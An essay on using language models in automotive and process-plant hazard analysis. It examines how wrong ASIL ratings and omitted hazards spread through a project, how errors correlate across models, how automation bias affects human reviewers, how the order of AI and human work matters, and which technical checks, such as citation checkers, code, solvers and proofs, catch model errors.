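A model can pass both tests and still propose procedures for everything, because its bias toward procedures does not depend on the wording. Detecting this bias requires comparing the model's safeguards with a set that experts proposed for the same plant. Reviewers classify each safeguard as hazard elimination, a physical barrier or a procedure, without knowing who wrote it. If procedures make up 80 percent of the model's list and 40 percent of the experts' list, the model has a bias that no single entry would reveal.

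Reviewers should count rating errors in both directions. SAFARI's false QM ratings show that models underrate hazards, but in one published example a model overrated one. A pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts chose C1, which gave ASIL B, while the model chose C3, which gave ASIL D.

Good sets of expert-written HAZOP worksheets are scarce. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Because Liang and Sin lacked industrial reference data, they evaluated the system by comparing workflows and asking experts for their opinions. A company with its own archive of HAZOP worksheets can more easily assemble a reference set. It should choose worksheets from the same design stage as the new project, leave out any that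 a model helped to write, and check whether its experts relied too heavily on procedures.

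## How one wrong output spreads through a project

Engineers use hazard ratings to decide which parts to buy, which tests to run and which hazards need no more work, so one wrong rating can affect many later decisions.

### A rating that is too high

In the SAFARI case that a model overrated, a car is slowing down at 40 kilometres per hour as it approaches an urban intersection, and its motor produces unrequested torque while someone is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts and the model both rated exposure E4 and severity S3. The experts rated controllability C1, which gives a total of 8 (ASIL B), but the model rated it C3, which gives 10 (ASIL D).

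Wu and colleagues think the model focused on how bad a collision would be and did not account for the driver's chance to avoid it. If so, it counted severity twice, once in the severity rating (S3) and again in the controllability rating (C3). Even without slowing further, the car would take about three seconds to reach the crossing.

The two letters lead to quite different projects under ISO 26262:

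| | ASIL B | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hardware failures that may directly violate the safety goal | At most 10% | At most 1% |
| Target rate for violations caused by random hardware failures | Below 1 in 10 million hours | Below 1 in 100 million hours |
| Code coverage that the standard most strongly recommends for unit tests | Every branch | Every branch, plus the separate effect of every condition |

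The hardware figures are recommendations for ASIL B and requirements for ASIL D. One line of code can show the difference in testing. Suppose the software allows torque only if the pedal is pressed, the brake is released and the speed signal is valid. Two tests cover both branches, one where torque is allowed and one where it is not. Showing that each condition independently affects the result takes at least four tests.

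To reach the ASIL D figures, a team might add a second processor, more self-tests and more independent review. The extra cost depends on the car. A hazard takes the highest rating from any situation, so one wrong D raises the requirements for the whole hazard if every other situation rates C or lower. If another situation already rates D, as it does for uncontrolled propulsion in the study by Becker and colleagues, the model's mistake adds no cost.

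Overrating a hazard can also make a car less safe. A controller that cuts torque at the slightest disagreement between sensors will sometimes cut it when nothing is wrong, and loss of power is one of the drive motor's seven hazards. But people tend to notice this kind of error later, because whoever pays for the second processor has a reason to ask why the hazard needs it.

### A rating that is too low

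At the same intersection, a one-class error in the other direction, rating controllability as C0 instead of C1, would have removed the hazard from the safety process. The event would have received no ASIL, which in practice has the same effect as a wrong QM rating.

A hazard rated QM needs no safety goal under the standard. Without one, nobody derives requirements for detecting the fault, so testers have no reason to inject it and time the car's response. The software team still writes and tests the torque function to its usual level of quality, and the function passes every test the team runs.

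The usual completeness checks do not detect requirements that were never written. Suppose a model had rated a hazard QM, and 20 of the 202 requirements that Becker and colleagues wrote depended only on that hazard. The team would have written 182 requirements instead. A traceability tool checks that every requirement has a goal above it and a test below it, so it would report 100 percent in both cases.

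The wrong rating stays in the hazard table, where someone could still question it. But the people who write requirements and tests start from the safety goals, so they may never see the rating.

One wrong QM rating often does no damage, because the same hazard may be rated higher in another driving situation. A consistent bias toward low ratings removes that protection, because it lowers the other ratings too.

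### Invented and omitted hazards

An invented hazard gives people several chances to notice it, whereas an omitted one gives them almost none:

| Stage | Invented hazard | Omitted hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard table | Reviewers see a row that they can question | There is no row |
| Requirements | Engineers look for a fault that could cause the hazard and find none | Nobody looks |
| Testing | Testers cannot reproduce the hazard | Nobody writes a test |
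| Operation | The product may carry an unnecessary safeguard | The first sign may be an accident |

An invented safeguard has an effect more like that of an omission. If a model describes a second pedal sensor that the design lacks, an engineer may lower a rating or close a hazard because of it.

Missing context can spread through a project as far as a missing hazard. In the SAFARI case where the expert described the car as going downhill and the model did not, an engineer working from the model's sentence would probably calculate for level ground. In the earlier torque example, that calculation would allow the fault to last 0.5 seconds instead of 0.43. Testers would then check the 0.5-second limit on a level track, and the car would pass.

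### Repetition that looks like confirmation

Safety documents are designed to reuse information from one another, so a hazard's ASIL reappears in the safety goal, the requirements and the safety case. A reader who finds the same rating in all three may mistakenly conclude that three teams arrived at it independently.

Suppose an engineer starts out thinking that a C1 rating is as likely to be right as wrong, and that an analysis is four times as likely to give C1 when C1 is right as when it is wrong. Three independent analyses that all give C1 raise the odds that the rating is right to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. Three documents that copy one analysis raise them only to 4 to 1, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the rating is wrong.

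The copying can also continue into the next project. If a company's prompts included solved cases from its own archive, and the archive contained a model's uncorrected mistakes, the next model would receive those mistakes as examples of correct work. Its answer would then agree with the archive, and the agreement would look like independent confirmation.

A case from military intelligence shows how quickly an AI output can gain authority. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to Schuler's (2026) summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special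 Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and found the error. One of CNN's four sources said the episode "almost started a war".

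The account relies on unnamed sources, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Decisions in intelligence work can also follow a report within hours, while an engineering project usually leaves months for someone to notice a mistake. But engineers, like the analyst, use models both to reach a conclusion and to put it into the standard template. The familiar format apparently made the analyst's report look like conventional intelligence, and a correctly filled-in HARA table could make a model's guess look credible in the same way. The officials found the error by going back to the evidence behind the report. For a risk rating, that evidence is the driving situation and the design documents.

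### Errors passed from tools to models

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. Companies can chain agents, so that one lists hazards, another rates them and a third writes requirements. Suppose a chain has five agents, and each introduces errors into 2 percent of the correct entries it receives. If no agent corrects the errors it inherits, about 9.6 percent of the entries are wrong at the end. If each agent fixes half of them, under 4 percent are wrong.

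The reliability of a chain of models depends heavily on whether each model checks its input. In a study published in October 2026, Liu and Gao gave a code analysis tool's output to 11 model configurations from four vendors. The tool's false assurances misled the models more than its false alarms did.

The models could often have caught the false assurances. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat disputed the tool's notes in 80 percent of its answers when the notes contained a false alarm, but in only 28 percent when they contained a false assurance. When the researchers asked it to check each claim against the code as a separate task, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. Liu and Gao suggest that an assurance leads a model to stop checking, but acknowledge that their study does not prove this.

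Some models behaved differently. Kimi K2.6 flagged most functions as vulnerable regardless of the notes. Qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. False assurances at first seemed not to affect it, but they lowered its detection rate by 11 percentage points on a later set of functions.

Telling the models to be careful did not solve the problem. One version of the prompt that presented the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the functions used to choose that version, but by only 7 points on new functions, which could have been chance. A separate checking step worked better. It tested each note against the code and showed the model which notes the code contradicted. With false assurances, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 54 to 66 percent, and with true notes it did not change. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large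 and could also have been chance.

The study covers a single handover, and the researchers wrote false notes that a careful reader could refute from the code itself. Refuting "relief valve adequate" in an old HAZOP worksheet may take a calculation or a plant visit. A rating agent doesn't have the results of either unless someone supplies them, so false assurances could do more damage in hazard analysis than they did in this test.

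### When several checks miss the same error

The obvious defence is to add more checks. How much they help depends on whether they fail separately.

If two pedal sensors share a power supply, both will fail when the supply does. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The equivalent in reviewing is a *common-cause error*, in which one underlying fault defeats several checks at once. For example, an incomplete description of the system can mislead everyone who reads it, and two review tools that run on the same language model may make the same mistake.

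Suppose three checks each miss 20 percent of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, get past all three. Now suppose the three checks share 30 percent of their misses. These shared misses make up 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, of all errors. Each check also misses another 14 percent independently, so about 0.14³, or 0.3 percent, get past all three that way. About 6.3 percent of errors therefore get through, nearly eight times as many as with independent checks.

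Reliability engineers use the same approach, the beta-factor model, for redundant hardware. For n checks that each miss a share m of errors, with a fraction β of the misses common to all of them, the share that gets through is approximately:

βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ

| Share of misses common to all three checks (β) | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
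| 100% | 20.0% |

These inputs are illustrative, but the formula shows which improvements are worth making. Adding seven more checks with the same shared weakness would lower the figure only from 6.3 to 6.0 percent. Halving every check's miss rate instead would lower it to 3.0 percent. Reducing the shared part from 30 to 10 percent would lower it to 2.6 percent, even if no single check became more accurate.

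### How often different models make the same mistakes

The measurements come from language tasks, law and programming rather than hazard analysis, and they all show substantial overlap.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli measured how strongly each pair's errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The average was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

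9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models with this level of correlation can never make the panel worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong about one time in 11.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The average model was wrong on about 320 items, so these 51 make up roughly 16 percent of its errors. Any three of the models were all wrong on at least these 51 items, and probably on more, so the 30 percent in the example above is plausible.

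Some of these errors are debatable because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. The nine models also predate the current leading ones, but newer models may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Kohli cites the study's finding that, on some benchmarks, models gave the same answer to 60 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

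Errors overlapped even more in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Voting therefore often discarded a correct answer. An engineer who uses several models to look for hazards should investigate even those that only one model proposed.

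The most favourable evidence for using several models comes from programming. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch decision program. The programmers' programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron and colleagues gave the task to AI coding agents instead, using 23 models and three programming languages. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that had passed an initial screening. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

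Voting still helped on average. A single program failed an average of 387 times, and a majority vote of three programs failed an average of 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. These figures imply that the other 5,452 failed about 416 times on average, slightly more than the average single program. Voting therefore gave little or no protection for about a third of the trios.

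Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially difficult or ambiguous. Counting failures on the same input can understate how many failures share a cause, because failures that look different can have the same root cause. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore adds a manual search for common faults. In hazard analysis, one model might miss a hazard during charging and another a hazard during towing because the system description covers only normal driving. A third model working from the same description would probably miss both.

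## Why human reviewers miss errors, and how the order of work matters

A company worried that several models will make the same mistake can have an engineer review the output instead. Engineers should make a good second check because they miss different errors than models do, but an engineer who reads the model's draft first is no longer working independently of it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to overlook what it did not flag. Suppose a model's hazard table rates a runaway motor C1 when C3 is right, and has no row for faults while the car is being towed. An engineer who approves the C1 rating makes what psychologists call a commission error, which is accepting wrong advice. It is an omission error if the engineer would normally have thought of towing but doesn't because the table looks complete.

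Reviewers have more trouble catching missing rows than wrong ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal documents drafted by AI. A lawyer can check a false citation against the record, but must redo the work to find a precedent the draft left out. Telling reviewers to be careful may not help much. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people paid less attention to whatever a machine was handling.

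### How many errors reviewers catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves to control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment.

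The workers caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that broke a rule about which figures count, although every screen displayed the rules. One suggestion was correct, but recognising this took some knowledge of how companies account for electricity, and only 21 percent of the workers judged it correctly. In a hazard analysis, a wrong controllability class is closer to a broken rule than to a spelling error such as a mistyped part number.

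Half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, than the other half. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. In safety work, rejecting a correct suggestion wastes some time, whereas accepting a wrong one may let an error into the design. A review form that requires a written justification for every change, but only a tick for approval, could therefore do harm even if overall accuracy stays the same.

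Workers who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong did not matter either, so an early run of mistakes did not make people more careful. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows how many errors people missed but not how many of those misses the suggestions caused.

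Physicians did poorly on a more familiar task. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of them, and only one physician fixed all four. Even so, 90 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

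Evidence is mixed on whether omissions are harder for people to catch than false statements. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, suggests that they are, because a reviewer has to recognise what is absent. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in Biro's planted-error research caught about a quarter to a third of each type of error. It also cites a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4 percent of omissions.

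Review is still well worth doing. According to *For the record*, review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But a clinician can often compare a note with what the patient said, while a safety engineer's design documents do not list the hazards. Omitted hazards are therefore probably harder to find than omitted symptoms.

### Experts doing their own work

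In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on screen. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires.

In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right the first time followed the AI to a wrong answer. In 29 others, the AI led an expert from a wrong answer to a right one. The estimates still became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A tool can therefore improve the average estimate while moving some estimates to the wrong side of a threshold. In risk ratings, crossing one class boundary can change the ASIL.

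The 7 percent figure is hard to interpret. Many of the AI's estimates were accurate, so the share of wrong advice that misled an expert must be higher. But people's estimates vary from day to day, so some of the 38 answers might have changed anyway, and no group repeated the task without the AI for comparison.

The experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI turned a right answer into a wrong one 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases grew from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points with the countdown. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

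Other research suggests that automation bias is weaker when experts do real work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, and these included all four that found none.

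This is a good reason not to apply the online workers' error rates directly to engineers. But the comparison rests on a few studies that also differed in other ways. Most of those that found bias asked for predictions from incomplete data, which Ziadeh and Knoche consider harder than judging present facts. Hazard analysis is expert work, which should weaken the bias, but it also involves predicting from incomplete data, which should strengthen it. And the physicians in Biro's study missed most of the planted errors even though they were answering the kind of message they handle at work.

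### When an explanation helps the reviewer

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations make people rely too much on AI. Liu and Gao summarize this research and write that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

The earlier calculation of how long unwanted motor torque can last meets that condition. A paragraph defending a C2 rating usually does not, because a reviewer can check it only by rating the hazard from scratch, yet the paragraph can still make the rating more persuasive.

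Giving reviewers more information has had inconsistent effects. Ziadeh and Knoche describe studies in which people spent longer on a recommendation after seeing evidence against it, and others in which such evidence only added to their workload. Descriptions of a tool's training data and known weaknesses reduced automation bias in some studies and had no effect in others. When people review images or long texts, fatigue can lead them to look only at what the AI has highlighted, so Ziadeh and Knoche recommend telling them what the AI is likely to miss. In a hazard review, a note that the model often overlooks maintenance work might be more useful than another paragraph about the hazards it found.

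### The competence shadow

In March 2026, Siddique proposed a mathematical model of how an AI's draft affects the engineer who reviews it. The "competence shadow" is the range of hazards that the engineer no longer considers because of the draft. Four mechanisms produce it, and each leaves the engineer with only a fraction of their normal ability to find what the AI missed:

| Mechanism | Effect on the engineer | Assumed fraction left |
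|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Thinks in the draft's categories | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | Spends most of the time checking existing entries | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | Drops some findings because the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Has less time, because managers see how fast the AI works | 0.6 |

The fractions multiply to about 0.10, so an engineer who would find 85 percent of all safety issues working alone would find only about 8.6 percent of those the AI missed.

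Siddique then compares four ways of dividing the work. In the formulas below, h is the share of issues one person finds alone (0.85), a is the share the AI finds (0.65), s is the combined fraction from the table (0.10), and k is the number of people.

- **AI first:** the AI writes a draft and people review it. The share of issues found is a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s × h)ᵏ]. With one reviewer, this is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68 percent.
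- **Independent work:** the people and the AI each analyse the system without seeing the others' results, and a lead analyst merges the lists. The share is 1 − c × b − (1 − c) × (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − a), where c is how strongly the analysts' misses are correlated (0.3) and b is the chance of a shared blind spot (0.4). With three people, it is 88 percent.
- **Clerical AI:** people do all the safety reasoning, and the AI handles formatting, templates and cross-references. The share is h × (1 − e × d), where e is the chance that safety reasoning slips into the clerical work (0.03) and d is the share of issues this would affect (0.5). The result is 84 percent.
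- **Human first:** an engineer completes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing. The share is h + (1 − h) × p × (1 − r) × a, where p is the share of the AI's new findings that the engineer accepts (0.7) and r is how far the engineer's list narrows the AI's search (0.3). The result is 90 percent.

An engineer working alone finds 85 percent. On these figures, letting the AI draft first lowers that rate by 17 points, while having the engineer go first raises it by 5 points.

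### Recalculating the comparison

The published percentages are based on different assumptions about staffing and time. The 68 percent for AI-first work is based on one reviewer with 40 percent less time, the 88 percent for independent work on three people with no time cut, and the 90 percent for human-first work on one person with no time cut. Siddique writes that time pressure also affects independent and human-first work, but leaves it out of the formulas for both.

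The comparison changes when each gets the same staffing and time. In the table, a 40 percent cut in time is counted as a 40 percent loss of the person's ability to find issues, as in the AI-first formula.

| People and time | AI first | Independent | Human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, full time | 70% | 84% | 90% |
| One person, 40% less time | 68% | 76% | 67% |
| Three people, full time | 78% | 88% | – |
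| Three people, 40% less time | 73% | 85% | – |

With full time, the AI-first arrangement still does worst. But if managers cut the schedule by 40 percent, a single engineer who works before seeing the AI's draft finds slightly fewer issues than one who reviews it. The cut barely affects AI-first work because the reviewer adds so little even with full time. In this model, having the engineer go first helps only if the engineer keeps enough time to do a proper analysis.

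The AI also adds almost nothing to the 88 percent. For three independent people, the same formula gives 87.9 percent with the AI and 87.8 percent without it. The AI makes more difference for one person, raising the result from 77.5 to 84.3 percent. But the 77.5 should be 85, because the formula subtracts 12 points for blind spots shared between analysts even when one engineer works alone.

The same 12-point deduction explains why human-first work appears to beat independent work, since the human-first formula doesn't include it. Without that deduction, the independent formula would predict that one person and the AI working separately find about 95 percent of issues, compared with 90 percent for human-first work. That ranking is more plausible, because an AI that works separately is not influenced by the engineer's list, and the formula assumes that the merged list keeps everything the AI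 finds.

One published number is simply wrong. Siddique gives a formula for how good the AI must be before AI-first work matches an engineer working alone:

a ≥ h × (1 − s) / (1 − s × h)

The paper gives the answer as 0.74, but its own inputs give 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914, or about 0.84. The correction strengthens the argument against AI-first work, because the AI would need to be nearly as good as the engineer.

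A larger problem is that the inputs are assumptions. Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured them in safety engineering and calls for experiments. Some probably exaggerate the effect. An engineer with 30 percent of the usual time for independent searching might find much more than 30 percent of the usual issues, because people tend to find the obvious ones first. With the same 85 and 65 percent figures, AI-first work would match an engineer working alone if the reviewer kept about 67 percent of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. The model uses 10 percent, and the studies of reviewers do not establish the true value.

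The model also counts only the real issues found, not the false ones. An AI that listed every conceivable hazard would score 100 percent, even if nine out of ten entries were nonsense. In the HAZOP test described earlier, at most 37 percent of the scenarios that language models wrote were valid, so sorting out the false ones could take much of the reviewer's time. The AI-first formula also makes the optimistic assumption that reviewers keep every real issue in the draft.

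Some evidence supports the general argument that the same tool can help or harm. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This finding supports matching the tool to the task, but it does not show which order of work is best.

### Analyse before seeing the draft

Most of the evidence for having reviewers decide before they see an AI's recommendation comes from outside safety engineering. According to Liu and Gao, this order reduces over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people relied on AI more when they saw its recommendation first. Deciding first could lead to more appropriate use of the AI and more accurate decisions.

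In practice, an engineer would save a dated hazard list and ratings before opening the model's version. Any later change would then be visible, and a second engineer could ask what new fact justified moving a rating from C3 to C1. If the two lists are kept separate, their overlap can also be used to estimate how many hazards both missed, as described earlier.

The engineer can then use the AI to challenge their analysis. Siddique points to a tool by Shentu and Trapp that suggests additional causes as an engineer builds a fault tree. The structure of the engineer's tree may still limit what the tool suggests, so giving a second copy of the model only the system description could help.

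This approach saves less time than reviewing a finished draft. A company could reserve it for hazard lists and risk ratings, where omissions and misjudgements do the most damage, and let the AI write the first draft of routine text. Siddique similarly recommends choosing an arrangement for each activity rather than one for the whole project.

### Reserve time to look for omissions

A reviewer checking a draft can tick off each row and know when the work is finished. Looking for missing hazards has no obvious end, so it is easy to cut when a deadline approaches. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort on checking, though this is a judgement based on research in other fields.

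The experiments indirectly support protecting the time set aside for review. The pathology experts moved further toward the AI's estimates when they worked under a countdown. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer caught more errors once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Without the adjustment, time and accuracy were almost unrelated. More time spent rereading the same draft may therefore achieve little.

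The reserved time is better spent studying the system than the draft. An engineer could list every operating mode in the design documents, such as charging, towing and repair, ask what could go wrong in each, and only then check whether the draft covers those hazards. Fox and colleagues found that a similar procedure helped AI reviewers detect missing facts in clinical notes, but they did not test it on people. No one has shown how many more hazards engineers find when a schedule protects this time, so the company should record what they find.

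### Seed known errors

A company can test how well its reviewers find errors by planting some in a draft and counting how many they catch, as Biro and colleagues did. The physicians in that study thought well of the drafts but missed most of the errors, so reviewers' opinions of a draft are a poor substitute for this test.

Suppose a company plants 20 errors and the reviewers catch 12, or 60 percent. They also find nine real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 15 in total and about six remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 percent. Pooling the results of several reviews would narrow the range.

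The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. The online workers caught most spelling errors but few broken rules, so a test made of spelling errors would greatly overstate how well reviewers catch wrong ratings. A useful set would include ratings one class too low, safeguards that the design lacks, and hazards deleted from a trusted analysis.

Deleting every trace of a hazard is difficult. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove all traces of a fact from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still present somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A hazard deleted from one row of a worksheet may similarly remain as a cause in another row.

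The company should also count how often reviewers reject correct entries, because otherwise a reviewer who challenges everything would get a perfect score. Someone outside the review must keep a list of the planted errors and make sure that all of them are removed before anyone uses the document.

The same method could supply the measurement that the competence shadow model lacks. One group of engineers would analyse a system from its description alone, and a comparable group would receive the same description and an AI draft with 20 known hazards deleted. If the first group found 16 of the 20 and the second found eight, the draft would have halved the engineers' ability to find what it left out. With the 85 and 65 percent in the example, AI-first work breaks even only if engineers keep 67 percent of that ability, so the company would find more hazards if the engineer worked alone.

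## Technical checks on model outputs

Software can catch some errors before an engineer begins to review a draft. Different errors need different checks, and a single row of a hazard table can contain several kinds of claim. Suppose a model drafts a row about the drive motor producing unrequested torque while the car waits at a pedestrian crossing:

| Kind of claim | What the row states | Main check |
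|---|---|---|
| Cited clause | The controller cuts torque within 200 milliseconds of a fault (controller specification, clause 4.2) | Compare the row with the document |
| Number | The car gains at most 0.6 metres per second | Recalculate in code |
| Rating | S3, E4 and C1, so ASIL B | Code for the ASIL, judgement for the classes |
| Cause | A short circuit to the 5-volt supply makes the pedal signal read "fully pressed" | Test a formal model of the circuit |
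| Completeness (implied) | Nothing else can cause this hazard | No direct check |

The safety goal limits the unwanted gain in speed to 1 metre per second, so the row seems to describe a safe design.

### Retrieval and citation checking

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model approved documents to work from, so that it relies less on what it learned in training. Software splits the documents into passages, finds those that best match the question and adds them to the prompt. The model writes its answer and cites the passages. A second program, usually another language model, can then compare each cited passage with the sentence that cites it.

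This catches most invented clauses, but the process can fail at several points. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) sorted the errors of a fact-checking system by cause, first with a small set of selected documents and then with full collections:

| Cause of the error | Selected documents | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
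| The search found it, but a later step dropped it | 2 | 3 |
| The model had all the evidence and still gave a wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| The software failed | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With selected documents, most errors came from misjudging evidence the model had, whereas with full collections the model usually never received the evidence. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because one of the three datasets defined sufficient evidence differently in the two conditions. But having the right pages in the collection was clearly not enough. For 39 claims, the full collection held every cited page, but the system judged only 13 correctly, compared with 26 when it used the selected documents. The records of a power plant or carmaker are more like the full collections.

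A failed search can also cause false alarms. *Peerify* (2026) tested claim checkers on statements that their source papers supported. In 36 percent of the 150 errors the researchers inspected, the supporting passage was not among the ten that the search returned. Most of the other errors came from checkers that were stricter than the test's definitions required.

Checkers do much better when they receive the right page. *AtomCite* (2026) describes one that detected 97.3 to 98.6 percent of the citation errors that two human annotators had confirmed. Every error it missed was a claim that the page partly supported.

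The hazard row contains an error of this kind. Clause 4.2 requires the controller to cut torque within 200 milliseconds of detecting a fault, and detection can take another 150 milliseconds. The row cites a real clause on the right subject and gives the right number, but omits the word "detecting". *Understanding before verifying* (2026) classes such overstatements as minor errors, less serious than unrelated or contradicted claims. That ranking may suit academic papers, but in a hazard table, whether a design meets its safety goal can depend on the missing word.

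A checker's advertised detection rate may not apply to harder cases. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that a check tuned to catch 90 percent of easy mismatches caught only 37 percent of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported. The easy mismatches paired a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper. A company should therefore test its checker on slightly overstated claims from its own documents, because randomly swapped citations are too easy to detect.

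### Calculations and lookups in ordinary code

Any step with a fixed rule belongs in ordinary code. If the model outputs S3, E4 and C1, a short program can add the class numbers and return ASIL B. Code can also convert units, reject a calculation that adds metres to seconds, and confirm that a part number or document exists. Unlike a model, it gives the same result every time, so engineers can test it once and reuse it.

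Correct code can still receive a wrong input. In the earlier torque example, the car accelerated at 3 metres per second squared. Multiplying that by the row's 0.2 seconds gives 0.6 metres per second, so the arithmetic is right, but the 0.2 seconds leaves out the detection time. Including it raises the total to 0.35 seconds and the gain in speed to 1.05 metres per second, which is over the limit. The program would have exposed the omission only if its formula had a separate input for detection time.

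A lookup function that returns a value only when given the relevant conditions, such as temperature, is a modest but useful protection against answers that omit them. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, asked Idaho National Laboratory's GPT-4o-based assistant for the Young's modulus (stiffness) of Inconel 690, an alloy used in nuclear plants. Three wordings of the question produced 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All three values are reasonable at room temperature, but the modulus falls to 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit, and none of the answers mentioned temperature.

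### Solvers and proof checkers

A solver searches for values that would break a rule. To test the cause given in the hazard row, an engineer could describe the pedal circuit with three statements:

- A short circuit to the supply puts 5 volts on the signal wire.
- The controller accepts a pedal signal only between 0.5 and 4.5 volts.
- The controller requests torque only when it accepts the signal.

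The solver would show that no combination of values allows the short circuit to lead to torque, so the row's cause is wrong for this design. An engineer could work this out by hand, but a solver can do it for hundreds of interacting conditions.

For longer arguments, a proof checker can read a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, and confirm that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof. AI-written, machine-checked proofs became practical for research mathematics in 2026, and proofs about engineering designs should become easier to produce too. Writing a formal statement that describes the real system is now the harder task.

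In the pedal example, the first statement covers a clean short circuit, but a corroded contact might put 4.3 volts on the wire, which the controller would accept as a pedal pressed almost to the floor. The car would then accelerate even though the proof was still valid. The model's row also left out the corroded contact as a cause, and the solver could not find it because nobody had put it in the formulas.

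A proof can also succeed only because the formulas contradict one another. No values then satisfy them all, so the solver finds no failure even if the design is unsafe. An engineer can test for this by asking the solver for an example of normal driving, which should exist. The engineer can also delete a safeguard, such as the 4.5-volt limit, which should make the proof fail.

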